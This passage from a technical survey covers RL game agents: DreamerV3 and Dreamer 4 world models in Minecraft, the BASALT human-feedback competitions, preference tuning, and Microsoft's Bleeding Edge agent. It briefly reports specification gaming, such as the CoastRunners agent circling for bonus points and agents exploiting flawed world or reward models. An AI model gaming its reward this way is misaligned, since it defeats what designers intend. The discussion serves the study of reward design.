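With VPT's controls and reward list, an agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner built with colleagues at Google DeepMind, obtained diamonds without any human recordings, which suggests that agents don't always need them to learn tasks with such rare rewards. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the system, and *Nature* published the work two years later as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025). Dreamer 4, which Hafner also built with colleagues at Google DeepMind, learned from human recordings alone and never played the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes it.

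Both systems use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game if the agent takes a given action. The agent practises on these predictions instead of in the game. The researchers call this "learning in imagination".

### How DreamerV3 practises on its own predictions

DreamerV3 trains three networks at once while the agent plays. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code from the agent's action, along with the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also has to reconstruct the observation from the code, so the code can't leave out too much. The actor is the agent's policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow a given situation.

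To train the actor, the program takes a moment from past play and lets the world model continue from there, with the actor choosing the actions. These imagined sequences last only 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds of Minecraft, so few of them contain a reward. The critic's estimate stands in for everything that comes later. In simplified form, the return of an imagined sequence is

$$\hat R=\sum_{k=0}^{15}\gamma^k\,\hat r_k+\gamma^{16}v_{16},$$

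where r̂_k is the predicted reward at step k, v₁₆ is the critic's estimate for the final situation and the discount factor γ is 0.997. Suppose two sequences contain no reward, but the critic values the final situation at 2 in one and at 1 in the other. Their returns are 1.91 and 0.95. If the critic expected 1.4 at the start, training makes the actions in the first sequence more likely and those in the second less likely. The full method blends estimates from sequences of different lengths.

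This helps with rare rewards because the world model learns from every frame, whether or not the agent earns a reward. In tests on 14 other tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on learning to predict rewards. The program also reuses old experience, training on each recorded step about 32 times. If the agent once stands at a furnace with iron ore, it can practise from that moment repeatedly without getting there again.

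The actor also receives the usual small bonus for randomness. To keep noise from outweighing this bonus when hardly any episode earns a reward, DreamerV3 scales large returns down and leaves small ones unchanged. Many methods instead divide returns by how much they vary, which magnifies noise when rewards are this rare.

### An easier interface and twelve rewards

The researchers built their version of the task on MineRL, a research platform for Minecraft. The agent saw a 64 by 64 pixel image, but it also received exact counts of more than 400 inventory items, the highest count of each so far in the episode, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath. At each step it chose one of 25 actions. Crafting an item took a single action if the agent had the materials and stood near a crafting table, so it never had to open a menu or drag anything.

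The agent could also break blocks much faster than a normal player, so it didn't need to repeat the same action many times in a row, which random play almost never does. With the break-speed multiplier at 100, breaking a log should take one attack instead of 60. An agent facing a tree and choosing randomly among 25 actions would then get a log about once every 25 steps.

Hafner and colleagues also fixed some faults in the environment. The original ended an episode as soon as the agent broke diamond ore, often before it could pick up the diamond. In the new version, an episode continued until the agent died or 30 minutes passed. They made each press of the jump key last 200 milliseconds, because a shorter press didn't always trigger a jump.

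DreamerV3 earned one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode. The items were the diamond itself and the materials and equipment needed to get it: logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table, cobblestone, a furnace, iron ore, iron ingots, and wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. The agent also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and regained them when it recovered. It had to discover that some items require several units of another. DreamerV3 used no human recordings, but people had designed its reward around the steps to a diamond, much as they had for VPT.

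### What DreamerV3 achieved

Each training run lasted 100 million steps. The paper puts this at about 100 days of game time, but at 20 steps a second it is 58 days, or about 1,400 hours, the figure given in the Dreamer 4 paper. Scientific American (2025) reports Hafner's estimate that DreamerV3 needs around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. He may have meant computing time, because a full training run also took nine days on one GPU, with 64 copies of the game running in parallel.

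The agents in all ten runs found at least one diamond during training, but by the end of training they obtained one in only 0.4% of episodes. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues gave the same task to three established algorithms that don't use a world model, and none of them found a diamond. DreamerV3 averaged a score of 9.1 out of roughly 12, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. They ran DreamerV3 with its standard settings but tuned IMPALA and Rainbow specifically for Minecraft.

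The other algorithms also started from random weights and had no human data, yet they typically collected five to seven of the items, and some got as far as the iron pickaxe. VPT's randomly initialised agent collected little more than a few sticks, despite having well over 100 times as much play. The easier interface therefore probably explains most of the early progress, and the world model the difference in how far the agents got after that.

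Hafner and colleagues also note that DreamerV3 trained on one GPU for nine days, while VPT used 720 GPUs for the same time. But DreamerV3 was solving an easier control problem.

### Dreamer 4: pretraining on recorded play

Dreamer 4 returned to ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, including dragging items around menus. It was trained only on 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings that OpenAI had collected for VPT, which included the contractors' actions and a log of events such as crafting an item. Hafner and colleagues chose to train only on recordings because this resembles robotics, where letting a half-trained agent practise can be slow or dangerous.

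Training has three phases. In the first, the system learns to predict the recordings. One network compresses each frame into a code, and a larger one learns to predict the next code from the earlier frames and the player's actions. The prediction method is a form of diffusion, in which a network learns to remove noise. During training, the program mixes the true code z₁ with random noise z₀,

$$\tilde z=(1-\tau)\,z_0+\tau z_1,$$

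and the network has to recover z₁. At τ = 0.25, for example, the mixture is three quarters noise. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes, where typical diffusion models need 64 or more. The world model can therefore run at 21 frames a second on one GPU, slightly faster than the game itself.

A person tested the world model by trying 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace, and succeeded at 14. The player completed five in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

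Most of this knowledge could come from video without recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the video but included actions for only 100 hours of it, the model achieved 85% of the benefit of having every action on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. They did not train an agent in that model, so the result shows only how well the model predicts video.

### Adding tasks, a policy and a reward model

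The second phase finetunes the world model into an agent. The researchers defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, and used the event log to mark where players completed them. The network receives a task as an extra input and learns to predict the player's next actions and whether the player has just completed the task. The action predictions serve as a policy trained by behavioural cloning, and the success predictions serve as a reward model.

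This reward model learned from events that the game recorded, so no one had to compare clips. The imagined game has no event log, so the reward model is needed to detect from the predicted frames whether the agent has made a pickaxe.

Training in this phase still includes video prediction, so that the world model keeps what it already learned. The task input can affect the predicted actions and rewards, but it cannot directly affect the predicted frames. If it could, the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine diamonds, and predict success whatever the agent did.

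The third phase is reinforcement learning inside the world model, which stays frozen. Each imagined sequence starts from a moment in the recordings. The program sorts the imagined steps into a set D⁺, where the outcome was at least as good as the critic expected, and a set D⁻, where it was worse. It then minimises

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}\big),$$

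where N is the total number of steps, α is 0.5 and β is 0.3. The first two terms make the worse actions less likely and the better ones more likely. A step that beat expectations by 0.01 counts as much as one that beat them by 5, which stops tasks with large returns from dominating.

The last term is a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the cloned policy. It puts the current policy first, the reverse of VPT's order, which discourages actions that the cloned policy would hardly ever take. This suits a learned model, whose predictions are likely to be least reliable for actions that people never tried.

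*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, compares this method to the training of language models, which are also pretrained on large human datasets and then trained with reinforcement learning on text they generate. It adds that Dreamer 4's world model is slower to sample from than those of earlier Dreamer agents.

### Success rates for each item

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 real games of 60 minutes. The table gives the percentage of games in which the agent obtained each item. The VPT agent is the early-game version trained by behavioural cloning, before reinforcement learning. The next three agents used only behavioural cloning on the contractor recordings, with task inputs. One started from random weights, one from Gemma 3 (a general model pretrained on images and text) and one from Dreamer 4's world model.

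| Item | VPT, cloned | Cloning from random weights | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | None | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
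| Stone pickaxe | None | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | None | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | None | None | None | None | 0.7 |

The VPT agent got some cobblestone without a pickaxe, through lucky events such as an exploding monster or a chest of loot.

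Practice inside the world model made little difference to the early items, which the cloned agent already obtained almost every time. It helped most near the end of the sequence, raising the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cutting the average time to make one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. These gains are in the real game, so a good part of the practice must have carried over. An agent trained this way could instead have learned to exploit errors in the world model or the reward model, as the Atari agents did with frozen reward models.

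The evidence on diamonds is weaker. The agent obtained them in seven games out of 1,000 (0.7%), and only about one in 40 games with an iron pickaxe also produced a diamond. Hafner and colleagues call the world model "far from a full clone of the game". Its context covers 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory it generates sometimes blur or change.

Pretraining on video of the game also gave the agent a better starting point than Gemma 3's much larger but more general pretraining. The comparison with random weights is less controlled, because the world model had trained on all the recordings, while the agent that started from random weights had trained only on the parts where players completed one of the tasks.

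The task inputs mattered more than the reinforcement learning. During the tests, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. Without task inputs, the agent cloned from the world model made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of games instead of 89.4%, and an iron pickaxe in 0.1% instead of 16.9%. The list included making a new crafting table before the stone pickaxe and another before the furnace, so the agent didn't have to learn to carry its table along, which was the planning problem Baker and colleagues had worried about with VPT.

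### Why the headline results can't be ranked

Hafner and colleagues write that Dreamer 4 substantially outperforms VPT's offline agent with 100 times less data. That ratio counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. Baker and colleagues trained their policy on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. Dreamer 4's contractor recordings also included the players' true actions, while VPT's video had inferred ones. An agent trained to imitate the contractor recordings, without task inputs or a world model, still made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of games, so better data and a newer network explain part of Dreamer 4's lead. The comparison also leaves out the version of VPT finetuned on house-building, which made wooden and stone tools.

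More importantly, the claim is about VPT before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning in the real game, VPT obtained diamonds far more often than either Dreamer system.

| | VPT after reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | 128 × 128 image | 64 × 64 image, inventory and health | 360 × 640 image and current task |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | 25 actions, one-step crafting, fast block breaking | Mouse and keyboard |
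| Human recordings | 70,000 hours of video, plus contractor play to label it | None | 2,541 hours of contractor play |
| Source of reward | Hand-written points for items | Hand-written points for 12 items | Reward model trained on logged events |
| Play during training | About 200,000 hours | About 1,400 hours | None |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

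These differences helped each agent in some ways and hurt it in others. VPT had the least time in each game but by far the most practice. DreamerV3 had the easiest controls but no examples to copy and no instructions to follow. Dreamer 4 had the longest games and a written plan, but it could never see the results of its own mistakes in the real game. None of the three papers tests DreamerV3 with a mouse and keyboard, or VPT with one-step crafting, so the percentages can't show which training method is better.

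These results show that whether an agent can learn to get diamonds from scratch depends on the conditions. Human recordings can help an agent reach the next reward, but so can simpler controls and a reward for each step toward the diamond. Hafner and colleagues did not test whether DreamerV3 could learn from a reward for the diamond alone.

Their Atari results suggest it would be difficult. DreamerV3 scored 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge with the same settings as in Minecraft and no demonstrations, while a human player scored 4,753. In Pitfall, where rewards are also hard to find, it scored 0 and the human scored 6,464.

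## The BASALT competitions: Minecraft tasks that have no reward function

VPT and the Dreamer agents worked towards items that a program can count, such as diamonds. A program cannot check whether an agent has taken a scenic picture of a waterfall. In 2021 and 2022, researchers from UC Berkeley, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions ran two competitions on tasks of this kind, called MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks). They hoped that teams would train agents on many kinds of human feedback, but the highest-scoring agents relied mainly on imitation and hand-written code. The attempts to learn from preference comparisons did no better than plain behavioural cloning.

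### Why the tasks resist a programmed reward

If a programmer gave the agent a point whenever falling water appeared on the screen, the agent could pour its bucket over the nearest ledge and keep looking at the water. Extra points for height would send it up the tallest mountain, even if the view from there was dull. Each rule captures something about scenic waterfalls, but it doesn't reward the agent for anything else that makes them scenic.

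Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, argue that the problem arises because reinforcement learning treats the reward function as the definition of the best behaviour in every situation, when it is only flawed evidence of what the designer wants. Their example is an agent that was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners and went round in circles collecting bonus points, never finishing the race.

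They also argue that Atari is a poor test of learning from human feedback because much of the goal is built into how the games work. An agent that plays badly often dies or gets stuck, so agents driven only by curiosity can score well without ever receiving the score as a reward. Similarly, a simulated hopping robot can reach about a third of an expert's performance when it gets the same reward at every step. In Minecraft, by contrast, a player can keep playing indefinitely without ever making a waterfall.

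The competitions used the same four tasks in both years. The table gives the 2022 time limits and the average length of the human recordings. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) later published these recordings as a dataset in *BEDD*.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Average human recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Explore a plain and stop inside a natural cave, without digging down to reach it | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
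| Make a waterfall | Create a waterfall in the mountains, then move to a good viewpoint and take a picture | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, with a gate | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| Build a village house | Build a house in the local style and in a suitable place, then give a brief tour | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

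Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view when it ended the episode counted as the picture. In both village tasks, the agent also had to avoid harming the village. A program could detect some of the damage, but an agent could easily earn a reward for avoiding damage by doing nothing.

### How human judges ranked the agents

A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and decided which had done better or called a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these judgments into a mean rating for each agent and a standard deviation that measures the rating's uncertainty. A new agent's rating changes quickly because its uncertainty is high, while an established agent's changes slowly. The Elo system doesn't track uncertainty, which is one reason Milani and colleagues recommend TrueSkill for these tasks.

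To combine the four tasks, the organisers normalised the mean ratings within each one:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\bar x}{\max(s,1)}.$$

Here x is an agent's mean rating, and x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of all agents' mean ratings on that task. The lower limit of 1 matters when all agents perform almost equally badly. If s is 0.2, an agent rated 0.2 above average gets a score of 0.2, where ordinary normalisation would give it 1. This keeps tiny differences on a task that no agent can do from deciding the competition.

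These scores measure an agent only relative to the others in the same competition, so they can't show how much agents improved from 2021 to 2022. The judges compared agents only to evaluate them. Teams could train their agents however they liked, including without preference comparisons.

### The 2021 competition

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. None of the top teams collected human feedback during training, according to *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The winning team, KAIROS, combined an image classifier, a navigation policy that imitated the demonstrations, and hand-written routines for the rest. The second-place team, Obsidian, used an imitation method called IQ-Learn on every task.

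NotYourRL, in third place, followed the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues, with DQfD and a reward model. The team was short of time, so it used a program to produce the comparisons. The program always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted the higher-ranked clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team left the reward model out and submitted the agent trained by imitation.

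The 2021 retrospective suggests that the clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. For example, a network might recognise human play from steady camera movements without learning anything about waterfalls. High accuracy on comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will be useful for training.

No team made much progress on the village house. Even in the cave task, which the organisers meant to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

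### Finetuning VPT in 2022

For the second competition, the organisers supplied the pretrained VPT networks and asked teams to finetune them with human feedback. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports that 63 teams made 504 submissions over four months. This time all the agents could at least navigate, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

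The organisers also provided human demonstrations of the four tasks. These total over 600 hours according to the competition report, but 361 hours (651 gigabytes) according to the dataset paper. The higher figure may be the file size in gigabytes mistaken for hours.

The organisers retrained the finalists' agents with the teams' own code to check the results. Retraining for all four tasks could take up to four days on one Tesla K80, a GPU released in 2014, and use at most ten hours of feedback from human contractors. Teams could add up to 30 megabytes of their own data and pretrained models. The rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* page exempted the supplied VPT networks from that limit and allowed other public models if they had not been trained on Minecraft.

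The organisers collected 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 paid judges, who had passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and had to justify each choice in writing. The table shows the normalised scores of the prize-winning teams, two expert human players, a random agent, and a baseline that the organisers made by finetuning VPT on the demonstrations with behavioural cloning.

| | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
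|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
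| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The competition report's text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, which is neither the sum of its four scores (2.91) nor their average.

### How the three winners worked

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, looks for a target and then does something there. The team finetuned VPT by imitation on the cave recordings and used it to move the agent. They trained other networks on about 26,000 images, which they had labelled by hand, to detect caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. A hand-written controller switched between these components. To build a house, it ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors.

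This approach handled the parts of a task that people could describe in code. Judges found that GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players, but it did poorly on every other criterion, including choice of location and photograph quality.

UniTeam's agent used VPT to look up similar moments in the demonstrations. The pretrained network turned recent frames into a list of numbers, and the agent found the recorded moment with the closest list. It then copied what the human player had done next. It searched again when its situation drifted too far from the recording or after 128 steps, whichever came first.

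The third team, voggite, ran all the demonstrations through VPT once, saved the results and trained a small policy on them by behavioural cloning. This was much faster than training VPT itself. The team gave more weight to rare actions such as pouring water, which takes only a moment but matters more than another step forward. It also wrote rules for what should follow certain actions. For example, after emptying its bucket, the agent became more likely to climb down the mountain to take a picture.

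Only GoUp changed VPT's weights, and it did so by imitation. UniTeam and voggite used VPT to recognise situations and took their actions from the demonstrations.

### Two attempts to learn from preferences

KAIROS returned in 2022 with a method called preference-based IQ-learning, which combines demonstrations with human comparisons. It builds on IQ-Learn, which trains a Q-function to estimate the value of each action. Any such function implies a reward,

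$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'),$$

where V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows the action. Suppose the network values pouring water at 3.0 and the situation afterwards at 2.5, with a discount factor of 0.99. The implied reward for pouring is 3.0 − 2.475, or 0.525. IQ-Learn adjusts the Q-function so that the demonstrated actions have high implied rewards, which makes a separate reward model unnecessary for imitation.

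KAIROS added a reward model as an extra output of the VPT network. During training, people compared videos of the agent's latest attempts, and the reward model learned from their choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. The Q-function then trained on two losses, one for imitating the demonstrations and one for maximising the predicted reward. The policy also kept a behavioural cloning loss and a KL penalty between each version of the policy and the previous one. This penalty discouraged sudden changes but, unlike VPT's, did not keep the agent close to its starting policy.

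KABasalt also planned to train on preferences after an initial phase of imitation and preference learning from demonstrations. Its main contribution was connecting VPT to two existing libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning. Milani and colleagues write that the team "aimed for" a reward model based on preferences, but they don't say whether the agent the judges scored had learned from one, so KABasalt's score isn't clear evidence about preference learning.

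The competition's advisers gave both teams research prizes, which were awarded for ideas rather than scores. KAIROS scored 0.04 below the cloning baseline on average but beat it on caves and houses. That gap is tiny compared with the difference of about 1 between the baseline and random play. The result suggests that preferences brought no clear benefit, but it doesn't show that they did harm.

### Weak feedback or too few resources?

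The compute limit alone could explain why KAIROS gained so little. VPT's reinforcement learning took 480 GPU-days on a single task, while the BASALT limit works out to one GPU-day per task on an old GPU. Even an excellent reward model might have had little effect in that time.

Human feedback was also scarce. Ten hours split evenly over four tasks leaves two and a half hours for each. Ibarz and colleagues estimated a rate of 750 answers an hour, which would allow 1,875 comparisons per task, little more than a quarter of the number they used for one Atari game. Their clips lasted under two seconds, which is too short to show somebody building a house. The BASALT judges watched whole attempts, answered several extra questions and explained their choices, which took about five minutes per pair. At that speed, ten hours would produce only 29 comparisons per task.

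Engineering was also an obstacle. KABasalt had to deal with incompatible software before it could train on feedback, and Milani and colleagues describe VPT as difficult to finetune because of its size.

Comparisons also seem to provide little information in these tasks. Judges called a draw in 28% of cave comparisons, 31% of waterfall comparisons, and 44% of pen and house comparisons. If neither agent builds anything that resembles a house, it is hard to say which did better. A reward model trained on such attempts would get the least guidance on the tasks where the agent needs it most. More compute would not solve this unless the agent also started to produce attempts that people could tell apart.

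The competition can't separate these explanations, because the teams differed in their algorithms, labelled data and hand-written code at once. A better test could use the diamond shovel task from the competition's introductory track, which has a programmed reward for each crafting stage. Researchers could finetune one agent on this reward and another on a reward model, with the same starting policy and compute limit. If both failed, the cause would probably be too little compute or the learning algorithm. If only the agent with the reward model failed, they could add comparisons to see whether it needed more feedback or a different kind.

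For the four tasks without a reward, people could spend the ten hours on either comparisons or more demonstrations, with everything else unchanged. Ten more hours of demonstrations would add only about 3% to the existing 361 hours. Comparisons could therefore be a better use of people's time even if they weren't very informative, as long as they improved the agent.

### Later work on preferences in Minecraft

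Several members of KAIROS later tested a simpler method. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to chop trees, using a reward model that always ranked human clips above the agent's. People recorded 25 demonstrations but made no comparisons. The agent started in the same place in the same world every time, could collect at most four logs and had far fewer possible actions than in BASALT. It used an image encoder pretrained on Minecraft recordings but did not start from VPT.

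In its best episode, the agent collected all four logs, as the human player always did. On average over training, however, SQIL collected 13.8% more logs than the agent. SQIL is an imitation method without a reward model. It gives a reward of 1 for every step in a demonstration and 0 for every step its own agent takes. Both methods collected more than twice as many logs as an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, but that agent had no demonstrations. The demonstrations may therefore explain most of the improvement, and the experiment gives no clear evidence that fitting a reward model helped. Novoseller and colleagues suggest that the changing reward may have made training unstable.

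The dataset that Milani and colleagues released includes the judges' comparisons, which cost almost $15,000. Researchers can use them to compare a new agent with the 2022 entries without repeating the whole evaluation, or to train reward models. Milani and colleagues also suggest rough measures of progress, such as the number of mouse clicks, which can be used to estimate how many blocks an agent has placed. They warn against training on these counts because an agent could easily exploit them.

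*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence for preferences. It uses GROOT and STEVE-1, two pretrained instruction-following Minecraft policies. Each policy converts an instruction into a list of numbers, called a goal vector, that guides its actions. The method adjusts only the 512 numbers in this vector, whereas full finetuning adjusts 86 million weights.

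The agent first attempts the task many times with an ordinary instruction. A program or a person sorts the attempts, and training pairs 180 of the best with 180 of the worst. It then minimises

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t^{w}\mid s_t^{w},g)}{\pi(a_t^{w}\mid s_t^{w},g_{\text{ref}})}-\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t^{l}\mid s_t^{l},g)}{\pi(a_t^{l}\mid s_t^{l},g_{\text{ref}})},$$

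where w marks the better attempt, l marks the worse one, g is the new goal vector and g_ref the original. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β is 0.6. At the start the two vectors are the same, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the new vector makes the better attempt's actions more probable and the worse attempt's less probable, so that Δ reaches 2, the loss falls to 0.26. No reward model is needed.

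Across 17 short tasks, such as collecting wood or mining obsidian, the method improved GROOT's results by an average of 72% and STEVE-1's by 82%. A few tasks with very low starting rates inflate these averages. In one, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a 517% improvement. GROOT's median improvement was 34%.

Training on comparisons worked better than imitating the best attempts. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted the goal vector by cloning only the best attempts, GROOT's success rate at mining obsidian fell from 42% to 18%. Training on preferences between the best and worst attempts raised it to 57%. Preferences also beat this form of cloning on the other three tasks tested.

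Full finetuning on the same preferences worked about as well as adjusting only the goal vector in familiar settings. Adjusting only the vector did better on all six tasks tested when the landscapes, tools or object positions were different. This method also avoids the forgetting seen in NetHack, because the original policy stays intact and each task has its own vector.

The method still depends on what the policy can already do. STEVE-1 never succeeded at two of the tasks, before or after tuning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't work if the policy produces no successful attempts to learn from.

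The tests behind these results also differed from BASALT. The main tests lasted at most 200 steps, while a BASALT agent had up to 14,400 to build a house. Most of the preferences came from the game's own rewards, and Zhao and colleagues left out building tasks because the game provides no reward for them. They used human judgements for only one task, climbing a hill, with 40 good and 40 bad attempts. GROOT's TrueSkill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 each, and Zhao and colleagues describe their confidence in the ranking as "not high".

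## Preference finetuning in 3D worlds: Bleeding Edge and DeepMind's Playhouse

The BASALT teams had too little compute and feedback to test preference learning well. Two other projects tested it under better conditions. At Microsoft Research, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained an agent on one small task in a commercial 3D game, using preferences generated by a program. At DeepMind, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an agent to follow instructions in a simulated house, using millions of human judgements. Both projects started from agents pretrained by behavioural cloning, and training on preferences improved the agents in both.

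### One jumppad out of three

Bleeding Edge is a 2020 Xbox game in which two teams of four fight online. At the start of a match, each player appears at one of four points on a small island and crosses it to one of three jumppads, which launch the player onto the main island. Players choose a jumppad according to where their opponents are. Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that always took the same jumppad. Reaching a jumppad takes about ten seconds of good play, and an agent that acts randomly never reaches one.

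The agent received a 128 by 128 pixel image ten times a second and controlled the 12 buttons and two joysticks of a gamepad. Its policy network had 103 million weights and used about the last three seconds of play as input. The researchers pretrained it by behavioural cloning on 9,875 hours of unfiltered human play from 8,788 matches.

In 1,000 test episodes, the pretrained agent reached a jumppad 56% of the time. It went to the middle one most often, as human players do. Jelley and colleagues attribute the failures largely to differences between the recordings and the tests. The recordings featured 13 characters, but the tests used only one. The agent also started each test without earlier frames as input, while the recordings always provided some, such as an opening animation.

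They then finetuned the agent by cloning 300 selected recordings of the test character reaching a jumppad, 100 for each of the three jumppads. This raised the success rate to 89%, and the agent now used the three jumppads about equally.

Pretraining helped even on such a short task. An agent trained from random weights on the same 300 recordings failed about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for the pretrained agent. It also reached the left jumppad in fewer than 10% of episodes, compared with more than 30%. The pretrained agent sometimes missed a jumppad, hit the wall behind it, turned round and tried again, while the agent without pretraining kept running into the wall. None of the selected recordings showed this recovery, so the pretrained agent must have kept the skill from pretraining.

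### A reward model built on the agent's own network

The finetuned agent next played 2,400 episodes, and a program ranked them. Episodes that reached the chosen jumppad came first, then those that reached another jumppad, then those that reached none. Within each group, shorter episodes ranked higher. The preferences were therefore synthetic, and the researchers call the later reinforcement learning "Synthetic RLHF" on their project page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*.

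They used 1,000 of these episodes for training, which gives 499,500 possible pairs, the "500k comparisons" in their largest run. That figure overstates the amount of feedback, because every comparison follows from a single ranking. A ranking of 1,000 episodes contains at most about 8,500 bits of information, equivalent to 8,500 independent yes-or-no answers. The smallest run used about 100 comparisons, which need only about 15 episodes if the program compares every pair.

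To build the reward model, the researchers froze the finetuned agent's weights and ran each recorded episode through its network. At every step, they took the 1,024 numbers that the network computes just before it chooses an action. Two small networks then turned the numbers from all the steps into one score for the episode. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to train these two networks on the comparisons.

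Trained on about 100 comparisons, the reward model picked the better episode in over 90% of held-out pairs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in less than an hour. The agent's network had already learned to pick out the image features that matter for moving around the island, so the reward model only had to learn which of those features made an episode better.

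For comparison, the researchers replaced the agent's network with a fixed random transformation of each image. The resulting reward models were less accurate at every number of comparisons. For the right jumppad, accuracy even fell as comparisons were added, to about 20% when guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect that these models learned to prefer short routes from one particular starting point. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the held-out episodes came from the same agent, so the shortcut should have worked on them too. Because the random transformation was fixed, the experiment also can't show how well a reward model would do if it learned its own image features from the preferences.

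### Training towards the left jumppad

During reinforcement learning, the reward model gave each finished episode τ a score r̂(τ), scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training then minimised

$$-\hat r(\tau)\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_{t-H},\dots,o_t),$$

where H is the length of the policy's memory. This makes every action in the episode more probable, in proportion to the score. An episode that scores 0.9 has nine times the weight of one that scores 0.1. The method makes no attempt to work out which actions were responsible.

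The agent played 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, and the researchers updated its weights after every 16. They changed only the layers that turn the network's internal numbers into actions. They also tried a KL penalty but found it unnecessary, probably because most of the network was already frozen.

The agent learned to reach the left jumppad consistently even with the reward model trained on 100 comparisons, though this took most of the 600 updates. To speed up learning, Jelley and colleagues added a step they call preference fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They scored the training episodes with the reward model and trained the agent to imitate the top 20%. This improved the results with every reward model they tried. The agent imitated 200 of 1,000 training episodes, but with the smallest set of comparisons it would have imitated only about three.

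### Why the right jumppad was harder

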